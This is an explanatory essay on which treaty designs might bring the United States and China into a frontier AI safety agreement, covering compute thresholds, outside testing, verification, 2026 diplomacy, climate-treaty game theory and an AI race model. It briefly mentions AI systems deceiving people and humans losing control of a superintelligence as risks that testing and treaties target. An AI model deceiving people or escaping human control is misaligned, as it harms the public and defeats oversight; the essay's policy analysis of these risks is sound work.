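# Which treaty features could bring rival states into an agreement on frontier AI safety

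## What would an AI safety agreement ask of rival states?

An international agreement on AI safety would be a treaty or looser arrangement in which governments accept limits on how they and their companies develop the most powerful AI systems. The United States and China, where most of that development happens, have no such agreement. Researchers have published proposals for one since 2023, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Anything stronger faces an old problem in international politics. A state that holds its own developers back bears the whole loss of income and perhaps military strength, while every country gets the added safety, including those that held nothing back. The loss can be greater between rivals, because the other side may use the time to pull ahead.

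Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology and draft a legal letter. Companies train such a model by using thousands of specialized chips to process very large amounts of data and adjust billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model performs well. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and the totals for recent models exceed 10²⁴, a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

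*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of recent proposals, gives two reasons why treaty drafters care about compute. First, more training compute tends to bring more capability, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law, and more capability can bring more risk. Second, chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can find, count and withhold them, which they cannot easily do with ideas or software.

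Scholefield and colleagues divide the dangers into malicious use and malfunction. Malicious use includes faked content, cyberattacks and the making of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Malfunction ranges from unreliable or biased output to people losing the ability to control an AI system, which is the concern behind most of the stricter proposals. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how soon it could happen. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organization, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks would plausibly cause human extinction if developers built it before they knew how to align it with human interests. They add that a government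 unconvinced by this argument might want a halt for other reasons, such as misuse, mass unemployment or new capabilities that tempt a state to strike first. Rival states could therefore sign the same agreement for different reasons.

### From incident reports to a halt

The proposed obligations differ greatly in how much they would restrict developers. The lightest is incident notification, under which a government promises to tell the others when one of its models has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm, and development continues as before. Outside testing goes further, because someone other than the developer examines a model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at deceiving people. A compute limit restricts development directly, by requiring permission for training runs above a set number of operations or banning them. A halt stops the advance of capabilities for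 as long as the members keep it in force.

Drafters disagree widely about where to set the compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing "systemic risk", and a Biden executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Most of the international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set lower thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10²¹, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory may train models, and a few add a third, above which nobody may.

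Any such figure also becomes outdated as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. A model that would have exceeded the threshold one year can fall below it the next. Miotti and Wasil propose that members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on compute policy, argue for revisions as often as every couple of months. A state that joins therefore accepts a procedure for setting limits without knowing how strict those limits will become.

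Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty, under which development above a compute threshold may continue unless testers find the risk unacceptable. The threshold would be set by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries have created to test advanced models. Public testers would examine each model above the threshold while its developer is still building it, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. They would also try to provoke harmful behavior (red-teaming) and could demand a safety case, a documented argument that risks stay below a stated level. If the institutes judged a model too dangerous, member states would have to make sure its development paused.

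The draft also places duties on companies. Accredited private auditors would check developers' information security and risk management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one uses. Scholefield and colleagues write that the treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones. They make no exception for an international laboratory.

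The conditional treaty depends on safety tests, and the science of testing is young. Britain's institute wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues report Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for example, may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti wants tests realistic enough that a bad result would persuade policymakers to step in. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers produce positive evidence of safety. If testers must prove danger before a pause, a government can keep its leading laboratory running by disputing the proof. Requiring developers to prove safety would bring the treaty close to a ban, because nobody yet knows how to do it.

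Marta Ziosi and colleagues, whose work Scholefield and colleagues draw on, expect that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so institutes would have to recognize one another's results. The United States would then rely on China's test results for Chinese models, and vice versa. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, though five Chinese organizations together did similar work.

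Scher and colleagues leave far less to the judgment of testers. Under their draft, members would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Some models that existed when they wrote had already exceeded the upper limit. By the estimates they use, training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing AI systems, but developers could not train more powerful successors, potentially for decades.

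To enforce this, each member would have to locate the AI chips on its territory, with the help of its intelligence services and police, and move large concentrations of them into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, a small sum for an AI company. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Because better algorithms can raise capabilities without more compute, members would also have to forbid certain kinds of AI research, including at universities. The draft puts the United States and China at the head of the coalition and provides for export controls and, where necessary, sanctions against outsiders. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that members would forgo useful AI capabilities, industry and financial markets would lose money, inspections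 might leak secrets, and the United States would give up its technological lead.

### Joining, complying and checking

Participation is a state's decision to join a treaty, and compliance is keeping its promises once inside. If the halt were in force, a member that secretly trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP would be in breach, but a state that had never joined would not. A record of perfect compliance means little if the important states stayed out, or if they joined because the treaty required nothing they were not already doing.

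A government that expects its rival to cheat unseen has little reason to limit itself. Satellites can find a data center, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or serving customers. Both drafts therefore provide for tracking chips through the supply chain, monitoring power consumption and inspecting sites. These inspections include challenge inspections, which a member can demand when it suspects a breach and which the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows. Verification is necessary but not sufficient for a state to join, because a state can be certain that every member complies and still find it more profitable to stay outside.

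Environmental and trade agreements have used four design features to change that calculation. A trade restriction against non-parties bars members from trading certain goods with states outside the treaty. A side payment is money, technology or another benefit that a state receives for joining or complying. A financing mechanism is a standing fund, with rules on who pays and who receives, that covers the costs of compliance. A minimum-participation clause means that the treaty binds no state until a stated number or set of states has joined.

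### Where diplomacy stands

Talks between Washington and Beijing on AI grew out of their trade negotiations. On September 24, 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI within their regular economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the governments announced an AI dialogue to "exchange views" on risks and benefits, with another round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese one uses "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first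 AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

Even the incident channel is only loosely defined. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own models causes a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on November 17 that the public statements left open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. Without an agreed threshold for a serious incident, each government can decide for itself which incidents to report.

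Bessent had promised somewhat more for the November round. In a speech on November 10, he said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted in its summary that the plan included no commitment to slow development. Exchanging testing practices also falls well short of outside testing, because it gives neither government a right to examine the other's models.

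After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said that both leaders favored at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is a promise about how armed forces use AI. A state could honor it fully and still train models of any size, and Bessent said that it had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. It is also separate from the written declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Russian President Vladimir Putin on November 19, which Croucher (2026),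 in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarizes as dealing with reform of the United Nations, refined fuel, international courts and nuclear war.

The United States has come close to refusing binding limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. Bessent calls American laboratories' lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

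Beijing's tone is more cautious than Washington's. Xi said during the September visit that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026), while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. But Xi's principle came with no threshold or inspector. The announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) mentions the exchange of views and the incident channel, but no limit on development.

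The United Nations has so far concentrated on building shared knowledge. Its 2024 Global Digital Compact included a commitment to a scientific panel on AI. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis that the panel report on benefits as well as risks, to engage as many member states as possible. Such a panel could help governments agree on the dangers, but it would not oblige any of them to limit its AI development.

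Compared with what the two drafts ask, Washington and Beijing have taken roughly the first step, incident notification, and have not yet said publicly what would trigger it. Neither has accepted a compute threshold, an outside audit of its models or a duty to pause. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business is tariffs.

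## Why do costly treaties attract few members?

Economists studying cross-border pollution explained in the early 1990s why governments rarely accept heavy costs by treaty. A safer climate is a public good, meaning that it benefits every state, whether or not that state helped pay for it. A state can therefore free ride, relying on other states' restraint without restraining itself. A government can prevent free riding within its own country by taxing everyone, but no authority can tax sovereign states. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

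Under this definition, a treaty must pass two tests. It is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. Economists devised the tests in 1983 to study price-fixing cartels and later applied them to pollution treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource. *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1991) found that only a few countries would choose to cooperate. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the work that followed and put typical membership at two or three states without added incentives. Under the cost and benefit curves that economists often assume, membership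 is at most four, however many countries there are.

### Five states and one treaty

A small example, with payoffs from a laboratory experiment in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), shows where such numbers come from. Five identical states each decide whether to restrain a harmful activity. Each state gets 2 for every state that restrains the activity, including itself. A state that does not restrain it gets an extra 5.

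Each state gets 10 if all five restrain themselves and 5 if none does. If four restrain themselves and one doesn't, the free rider gets 13, which is 8 from the others' restraint plus its own 5. A state that restrains itself gives up 5 and gets back 2, so it loses 3 whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated.

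If the states can write a treaty, each first decides whether to join. The members then choose whatever is best for them as a group, while outsiders act in their own interest and do not exercise restraint. Two members would get only 4 each from restraint, less than the 5 each gets without it, so a treaty between two would change nothing. Three members would get 6 each, so they would choose restraint.

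| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get | An outsider that joined would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | – | 13 | – |

Three is the only size in the table that passes both tests. If one of three members left, the other two would give up restraint, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 6 to 5. An outsider that joined would fall from 11 to 8. In a treaty of four, a member gains by leaving, rising from 8 to 11, because the other three carry on. A member also gains by leaving a treaty of all five, where its payoff rises from 10 to 13. A treaty of two fails the test on joining, since either an outsider or the group as a whole gains when a third state joins. With one member or none, one more state joining makes no difference to anybody, and Barrett sets these cases aside by assuming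 that a state joins if it loses nothing by doing so.

Each of the two free riders ends up with nearly twice as much as each member, so every state would prefer to be one of the two outside. The treaty still raises the total payoff for all five states from 25 to 40, out of a possible 50. With more states, a treaty achieves a much smaller share of the possible gain, because the stable number of members remains three. With 100 states and the same payoffs, full cooperation would add 19,500 to the total, while a treaty of three would add 585, or 3 percent of that.

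*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997) gives a general rule for games of this kind. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above what a state gives up by restraining itself, divided by the benefit its restraint brings to each state. Here 5 divided by 2 is 2.5, so three states join. If each state's restraint were worth 3 to every state, only two would join, although full cooperation would now give each state 15. If it were worth 1.1, all five would join, but each would get 5.5, barely more than the 5 it had with no treaty. Full membership is therefore easiest to reach when states gain least from it.

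The rule has an encouraging exception when only two states matter and both gain from joint restraint. Both then join, because if either left, the other would stop restraining itself too, leaving nothing to free ride on. But the model assumes that each state can see what the other is doing and that all states are identical. It also assumes that members keep their word, so cheating does not explain why so few states join in the five-state case.

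### Who had to cut under Kyoto?

Actual treaties often have far more than three members. Economists have called this mismatch the "Paradox of International Agreements", as Harstad (2024) explains in *On International Cooperation*, a survey of the theory. Much of the paradox disappears when we look at what the members promised. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited industrialized countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012, attracted well over a hundred states, but according to Harstad, only 37 committed to reduce their emissions.

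Before the Kyoto Protocol, governments had pledged to cut emissions without a treaty. A 1988 conference in Toronto called for global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 20 percent by 2005, and Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each adopted that target. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) recounts that none of the four met it and that global emissions rose by 32 percent through 2004. Kyoto was supposed to do better by giving each industrialized country its own legal limit, but the limits required an average cut of only about 5 percent.

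Barrett traces each group's decision to what the limits would cost it. China, India and other developing countries joined because they did not have to cut anything. Russia's limit was its 1990 level of emissions, but its economy had shrunk so much after communism that by 2005 it was emitting 29 percent less than that. Ukraine, also limited to its own 1990 level, was emitting 55 percent less. Such countries could join without changing their behavior, and had surplus allowances to sell. The United States would have had to emit 7 percent less than in 1990, but by 2005 it was emitting 16 percent more. It stayed out, partly because it feared that polluting industries would move to countries without limits, a shift economists call leakage.

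The European Union fits the theory less neatly. Its 15 members at the time accepted a joint emissions cut of 8 percent without being threatened, and had achieved a cut of 1.5 percent by 2005. Germany and Britain had made large reductions, while Spain's emissions had grown by more than half. If the EU is counted as a single actor because it had a joint limit, the group that took on a real burden was the EU, Japan, Canada and a few smaller countries, which looks closer to the small coalition in the models. The models treat states as identical, so they cannot be used to predict which ones will volunteer.

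Canada's record under the Kyoto Protocol shows that a state could join voluntarily, miss its target by a wide margin and then leave. Canada had promised to emit 6 percent less than in 1990, but in 2005 it was emitting 25 percent more, not counting forests and land use. The government that ratified the protocol had itself forecast that emissions would be 45 percent over the target by 2010. Its successor gave up on the target and aimed only to slow the growth in emissions, and Canada withdrew in 2011. The 2005 figures predate the period when the limits applied, so they cannot show how the other members performed in the end.

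Barrett concludes that a climate treaty must get states to participate, get them to comply, and require large emissions cuts, all at the same time. Meeting only one or two of these conditions is easy. Kyoto's parent treaty, the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change, had nearly every country as a member and a perfect record of compliance, but it required no cuts. Barrett judges that Kyoto met none of the conditions, and that emissions would have kept rising even with full membership and perfect compliance. Negotiators also gained members by weakening the treaty's effect on emissions. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests before they would ratify, and they joined once they got it. Kyoto's minimum-participation clause also did little to change behavior.

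### Do stricter terms put states off?

Political scientists call this trade-off the dilemma of depth versus participation, where depth means how much a treaty makes its members change what they do. Behind it lies an older dispute about why states comply with treaties. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes observed that states mostly comply, even though treaties seldom provide for sanctions and members seldom use them. They concluded that states comply because of a general norm of keeping promises. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because states avoid treaties that require much.

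Barrett tested the disagreement by granting the Chayeses their point and assuming that every member complies fully out of respect for the norm. He still found that treaties attract few members when there is a lot to gain from cooperation. Under international law, states are expected to keep the treaties they join, but no norm obliges them to join. A treaty that can deter a member from leaving needs no extra punishment to deter it from cheating, because the most harm a cheating member can do is to behave as though it had left.

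The broadest statistical test gives the dilemma only partial support. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) compared how many ratifications 211 global environmental treaties and protocols had by 2006, adjusting for how long each had been open. Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30 percent fewer ratifications than those without. Treaties that dealt with global public goods had 45 percent fewer than those that dealt with domestic ones, as one would expect from free-rider theory. But monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference. Treaties with procedures for settling disputes had 29 percent more ratifications, and those that offered technical or financial assistance also had more.

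Bernauer and colleagues infer that negotiators do not always have to weaken a treaty to attract members. That is a reasonable reading of their data, but the data are a poor measure of how much a treaty demands of its members. The researchers recorded only whether a treaty had an enforcement clause, and they concede that many such clauses may be nominal, which would give governments no reason to fear them. Their sample also leaves out failed negotiations, which may have included the strictest terms. Finally, they count China's ratification of Kyoto the same as Japan's, although only Japan had to cut its emissions.

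In theory, a shallow treaty can sometimes achieve more than a deep one because more states stay in it. In Harstad's basic model, each further cut costs more than the last, and members choose the cuts that are best for them jointly. With the simplest numbers, and counting an indifferent state as willing to stay, a treaty of three is stable, with each member cutting 2 units for a total of 6. A treaty of four would require 3 units from each, and any member would do better to leave. If the treaty demanded only half of the jointly best cut, up to five states would stay, each cutting 2 units for a total of 10. Michael Finus and Stefan Maus made this argument in 2008 under the motto "modesty may pay".

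A modest treaty attracts more members only if each further cut costs more than the last. In the five-state example, halving both the cost and the benefit of restraint would leave the stable number of members at three, so the treaty would achieve half as much. Modesty is also of little use if the harm comes from a single large breach, because many small reductions would not then add up to safety. Another way to avoid the trade-off between strict terms and wide membership is to give members different obligations. Michael Gilligan showed in 2004 that the trade-off arises only when every member has to adopt the same policy. Kyoto's drafters varied the obligations, but they got many of their members by setting limits that did not constrain them.

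### What do treaties achieve once in force?

Ratification counts do not measure a treaty's effects. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to measure those effects across all fields of international law, using methods from medical research. They found 224 quantitative studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. As groups, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security did not.

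Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature under the drafters' control that showed promise of making treaties more effective. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not linked to greater effectiveness. The review counts a treaty as having enforcement only if a court, committee or other legal authority can deliver a specific sanction or consequence, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without such a mechanism.

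Trade treaties may have an advantage because members can withhold benefits from a state that leaves. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization, whose agreements govern most world trade, ruled that it had broken the rules. When the United States kept the tariffs, the organization's rules allowed the European Union to retaliate. The European Union drew up a list of goods for its own tariffs, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that had decided the previous presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due. Barrett points out that the United States never considered leaving the organization during the dispute, because a state outside it can lose the low tariffs that members give one another. Members of a treaty to clean the atmosphere lack this leverage, since they cannot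 deny cleaner air to a state that leaves.

Hoffman's review cannot show that adding an enforcement clause would make a weak treaty effective, because states choose which treaties to join and which clauses to accept. Treaties with enforcement may therefore differ from the rest in other ways, such as dealing with easier problems. To put outcomes as different as child labor and pollution on one scale, the team used z-statistics, which measure an estimate against its own margin of error. A treaty with a small effect can therefore score highly if the study had a lot of data. The combined analysis covered only 53 of more than 250,000 treaties. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that a finding of no measurable effect may mean that nobody has studied a treaty well.

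Two of the review's other results do not fit easily with a purely legal view of treaties. Effects were larger when researchers measured them from the date of signing than from ratification or entry into force. Hoffman and colleagues attribute this to the negotiations themselves, which create social pressure and change norms. Treaties from smaller negotiating groups also seemed to have more effect. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large conferences weaken a text bit by bit until everyone can accept it. If so, the dilemma between depth and participation would affect treaties before anyone ratifies them, and counting ratifications would not reveal it.

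### What would the others do if one state left?

The models behind the small-coalition result assume that states decide once. Governments deal with each other year after year, which makes cooperation look much easier. Suppose the five states play their game every year and agree that if any state cheats, all of them will abandon restraint permanently. A state that cheats gets 13 in the first year and 5 in every later year, instead of 10 every year. It gains nothing by cheating if it values next year's income at three-eighths or more of this year's. Game theorists have proved more generally, in results known as folk theorems, that any number of sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation.

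Barrett objects that the injured states would not carry out the threat. Once the cheat offers to return, every state would be better off restarting the agreement than continuing mutual punishment, and diplomats can always meet to arrange it. He therefore looks for a punishment that the punishers would want to impose. The mildest one that works requires the cheat to restrain itself for a period while the others do not. In the five-state example, each of the four punishers would get 7 during that period, 2 from the cheat's restraint and 5 from its own lack of it. If they forgave the cheat, each would get 10. They would therefore forgive, and a state that foresees this can cheat. With only three states, each punisher would get 6 from forgiving and 7 from punishing, so the threat is credible and the limit is again three states.

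Some of the more hopeful models change what a state expects to happen after it leaves. The standard test assumes that the remaining members stay together, although they may adjust how much they do. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed instead that any departure would destroy the treaty. A state leaving the five-member treaty would then get 5 instead of 13, so no state would leave. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens 1997) described the field as split between a pessimistic thesis that stable coalitions are small and an optimistic one that a grand coalition of all states can be stable. Grabisch and colleagues attribute the two results entirely to these different assumptions about departures.

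In 2006, Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis proposed an intermediate approach, in which a state considers all the further departures that its own might set off. In the five-state example, this does not sustain full membership. A state that leaves the full treaty can expect one more to follow and the remaining three to stay, which gives it 11 instead of 10. With six states, however, full membership is worth 12 to each. A state considering leaving would again expect the treaty to shrink to three members, giving it 11, so it stays. Foresight can thus sustain full membership, but only when the number of states is such that one departure would set off enough others to make the first state worse off.

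When the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the other governments went ahead on looser terms. A government thinking of leaving would therefore have had little reason to fear that the treaty would collapse. This gives some indication of how governments respond when one stays out, though one case cannot settle the question.

In 2016, Marco Battaglini and Harstad found another way to get larger coalitions, through investment in clean technology. In their model, a treaty limits emissions but leaves investment to each state. A state that expects new talks soon will invest little, because a country that has already built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, and the others will press it to accept a tighter limit. Short treaties are therefore bad for every state. But if an expected member stays out, the others may still prefer a short treaty so that they can admit it in the next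 round. The free rider also suffers from the low investment, so it may decide to join from the start. This depends on members being able to commit for a period they choose and expecting the absentee to join later. If the treaty could also set investment, the model would again produce only a small coalition.

A penalty for leaving is a more direct remedy, and Grabisch and colleagues find that it can make larger coalitions stable. In the five-state example, an exit fee of more than 3 would keep all five states in once they had joined. The fee would not apply to a state that had never joined, so an outsider facing a treaty of three would still get 11 by staying out and 8 by joining.

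## Is the AI race the same kind of problem as pollution?

The theory of pollution treaties applies only partly to frontier AI. Its most pessimistic result, that a stable coalition has only three members, assumes that several states matter, that each suffers only a small share of the harm it causes, and that none minds if another gains more than it does. It also assumes that states can see what the others do and that costs and benefits stay fixed during negotiations. Most of these assumptions fail in a race between two military rivals for a technology that could ruin whoever builds it. Some of the differences make a treaty easier to reach, and others make it harder.

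### Two rivals with a lot to lose

A climate treaty has to bring in dozens of states, but most frontier AI development happens in two. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the race as a contest between two states because computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated. In the pollution models, having only two states helps, because neither can free ride on the other. But development may not stay this concentrated. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research projects on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks) in 37 countries. They expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

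The private gain from continuing to develop AI is larger than the gain from continuing to pollute was in the environmental cases. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) put the market for CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, at about $10 billion when governments restricted them. The chip designer Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one is the size of a market and the other is the value of a company's shares. Scher's own rough guess was that the AI industry is about thirty times larger than the CFC industry was.

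But a polluter bears little of the damage from its own smoke, while a state that lost control of a superintelligence would suffer along with everyone else. A government that believes this may conclude that racing would leave it worse off even if nobody else stopped, a conclusion no state in the five-state pollution example could reach.

Rival states also care about relative gains, which the pollution models leave out. These are a state's gains measured against its rival's, and they matter when the rival could use an advantage against it. A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence first might fear for its survival, whereas Portugal may resent Spain for letting its emissions grow but has no need for that fear. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defense that stops every missile,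 and so cancel the enemy's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. But even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to attack in a crisis.

International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe. As a result, a treaty that would benefit both sides can still fail if one expects the other to gain more. A halt would make the United States give up its lead and could leave China stuck in second place. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological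 rise.

Some cheating would be easy to see. By Scher's estimate, one H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home, so a data center with 50,000 of them uses as much electricity as a town. Smaller sites are much harder to find, and he counts the ban on AI research among the weak points of his plan because inspectors would struggle to verify compliance. Late detection could also do more harm than it does with emissions. A country that exceeds its emissions limit adds slightly to gas that has built up over more than a century, and the others can respond at the next conference, whereas a secret training run might produce a lead that no later response could undo.

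AI also changes faster than treaties do. Kyoto's limits first applied eleven years after negotiators agreed on them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that four years earlier AI models could hardly program, and that they now write most of the code at the leading firms. A compute limit that took eleven years to apply would cover a different technology from the one its drafters had in mind.

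In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) tried to quantify such comparisons by grading several problems from low to extreme on five conditions. AI governance and climate change get the same grades for the number of actors, the harm each does to others and the size of the collective loss. AI gets worse grades for the incentive to defect when others do and the difficulty of enforcement, and its overall score is 3,981, compared with 1,000 for climate change. The grades are one author's judgment, and because each step up multiplies a grade by ten, only three steps produce the fourfold gap. Dasdan also counts companies as well as states, which is why AI appears to have as many actors as climate change.

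### When would each side stop?

Roussel and colleagues ask when pausing work on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once whether to race or pause, and then one of them builds superintelligence first. If the winner raced, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system, which would be ruinous for both states. If the winner paused to work on safety, that risk disappears, but pausing makes a state less likely to win.

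Four quantities determine the best choice. The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and economic size, and it sets the odds of winning when both states make the same choice. The winner's advantage, between 0 and 1, accounts for relative gains. If a state wins safely, it gets 1 and the other state gets 1 minus the advantage. The cost of lost control is a multiple of the value of a safe win, so a value of 5 means that catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good. Technological uncertainty determines how much luck matters. When it is low, a small lead or a burst of speed usually decides the race.

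Consider two states that are exactly level, with the maximum winner's advantage and low uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale). If both pause, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of coming first to 82 percent, which divides into a 69.5 percent chance of a safe win and a 12.3 percent chance of catastrophe. The model's formulas then give these average payoffs to a state:

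| Cost of lost control | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | Both race | It pauses, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

At a cost of 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, although both states would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption, and the prisoner's dilemma is one form of it. At a cost of 5, each state does best by pausing if the other pauses and racing if the other races. This is a coordination game, which they call Trust. At a cost of 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does, which they call Safe Harmony. For two level states, Trust begins at a cost of about 1.6 and gives way to Safe Harmony at about 8.9.

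The fourth situation, Subversion, arises only when one state has a clear lead. Suppose the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states pause, and the cost is 2. The frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because its lead is large enough to absorb the delay. The laggard races, because that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

A treaty is unnecessary in Safe Harmony, since each state would stop alone. It is most useful in Trust, where each state needs only enough confidence that the other is pausing too. The confidence required depends on the cost. With two evenly matched states and a cost of 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 percent likely to do the same. With a cost of 5, 20 percent is enough. Imperfect verification could therefore be enough for a treaty between badly frightened governments but not between mildly worried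 ones. In Subversion, the laggard gains more from the chance to overtake than from mutual restraint, so a treaty would have to reward it for pausing or penalize it for racing.

In Preemption, a mutual pause would not hold if states played the game only once, but governments can respond to each other. At a cost of 1, a state that breaks the pause gets 0.57 only if its rival keeps pausing. If the rival notices and starts racing too, the first state gets 0.28, less than the 0.50 it would have got from the mutual pause. So a treaty could hold even in Preemption if neither state could gain a decisive lead before the other reacted, which would require inspectors to be fast as well as accurate.

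### How far can we trust the model?

The model assumes a 15 percent risk, which the surveys behind it support only loosely. Roussel and colleagues cite median forecasts of around 5 percent for human extinction, and a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disasters on this scale. But the model needs the difference in risk between racing and pausing, which these figures do not provide. It also uses the same number for the danger of racing and for the speed that racing brings. Replacing 15 percent with 5 shrinks the range of costs that produces Trust between level states from 1.6–8.9 to 2.9–5.2.

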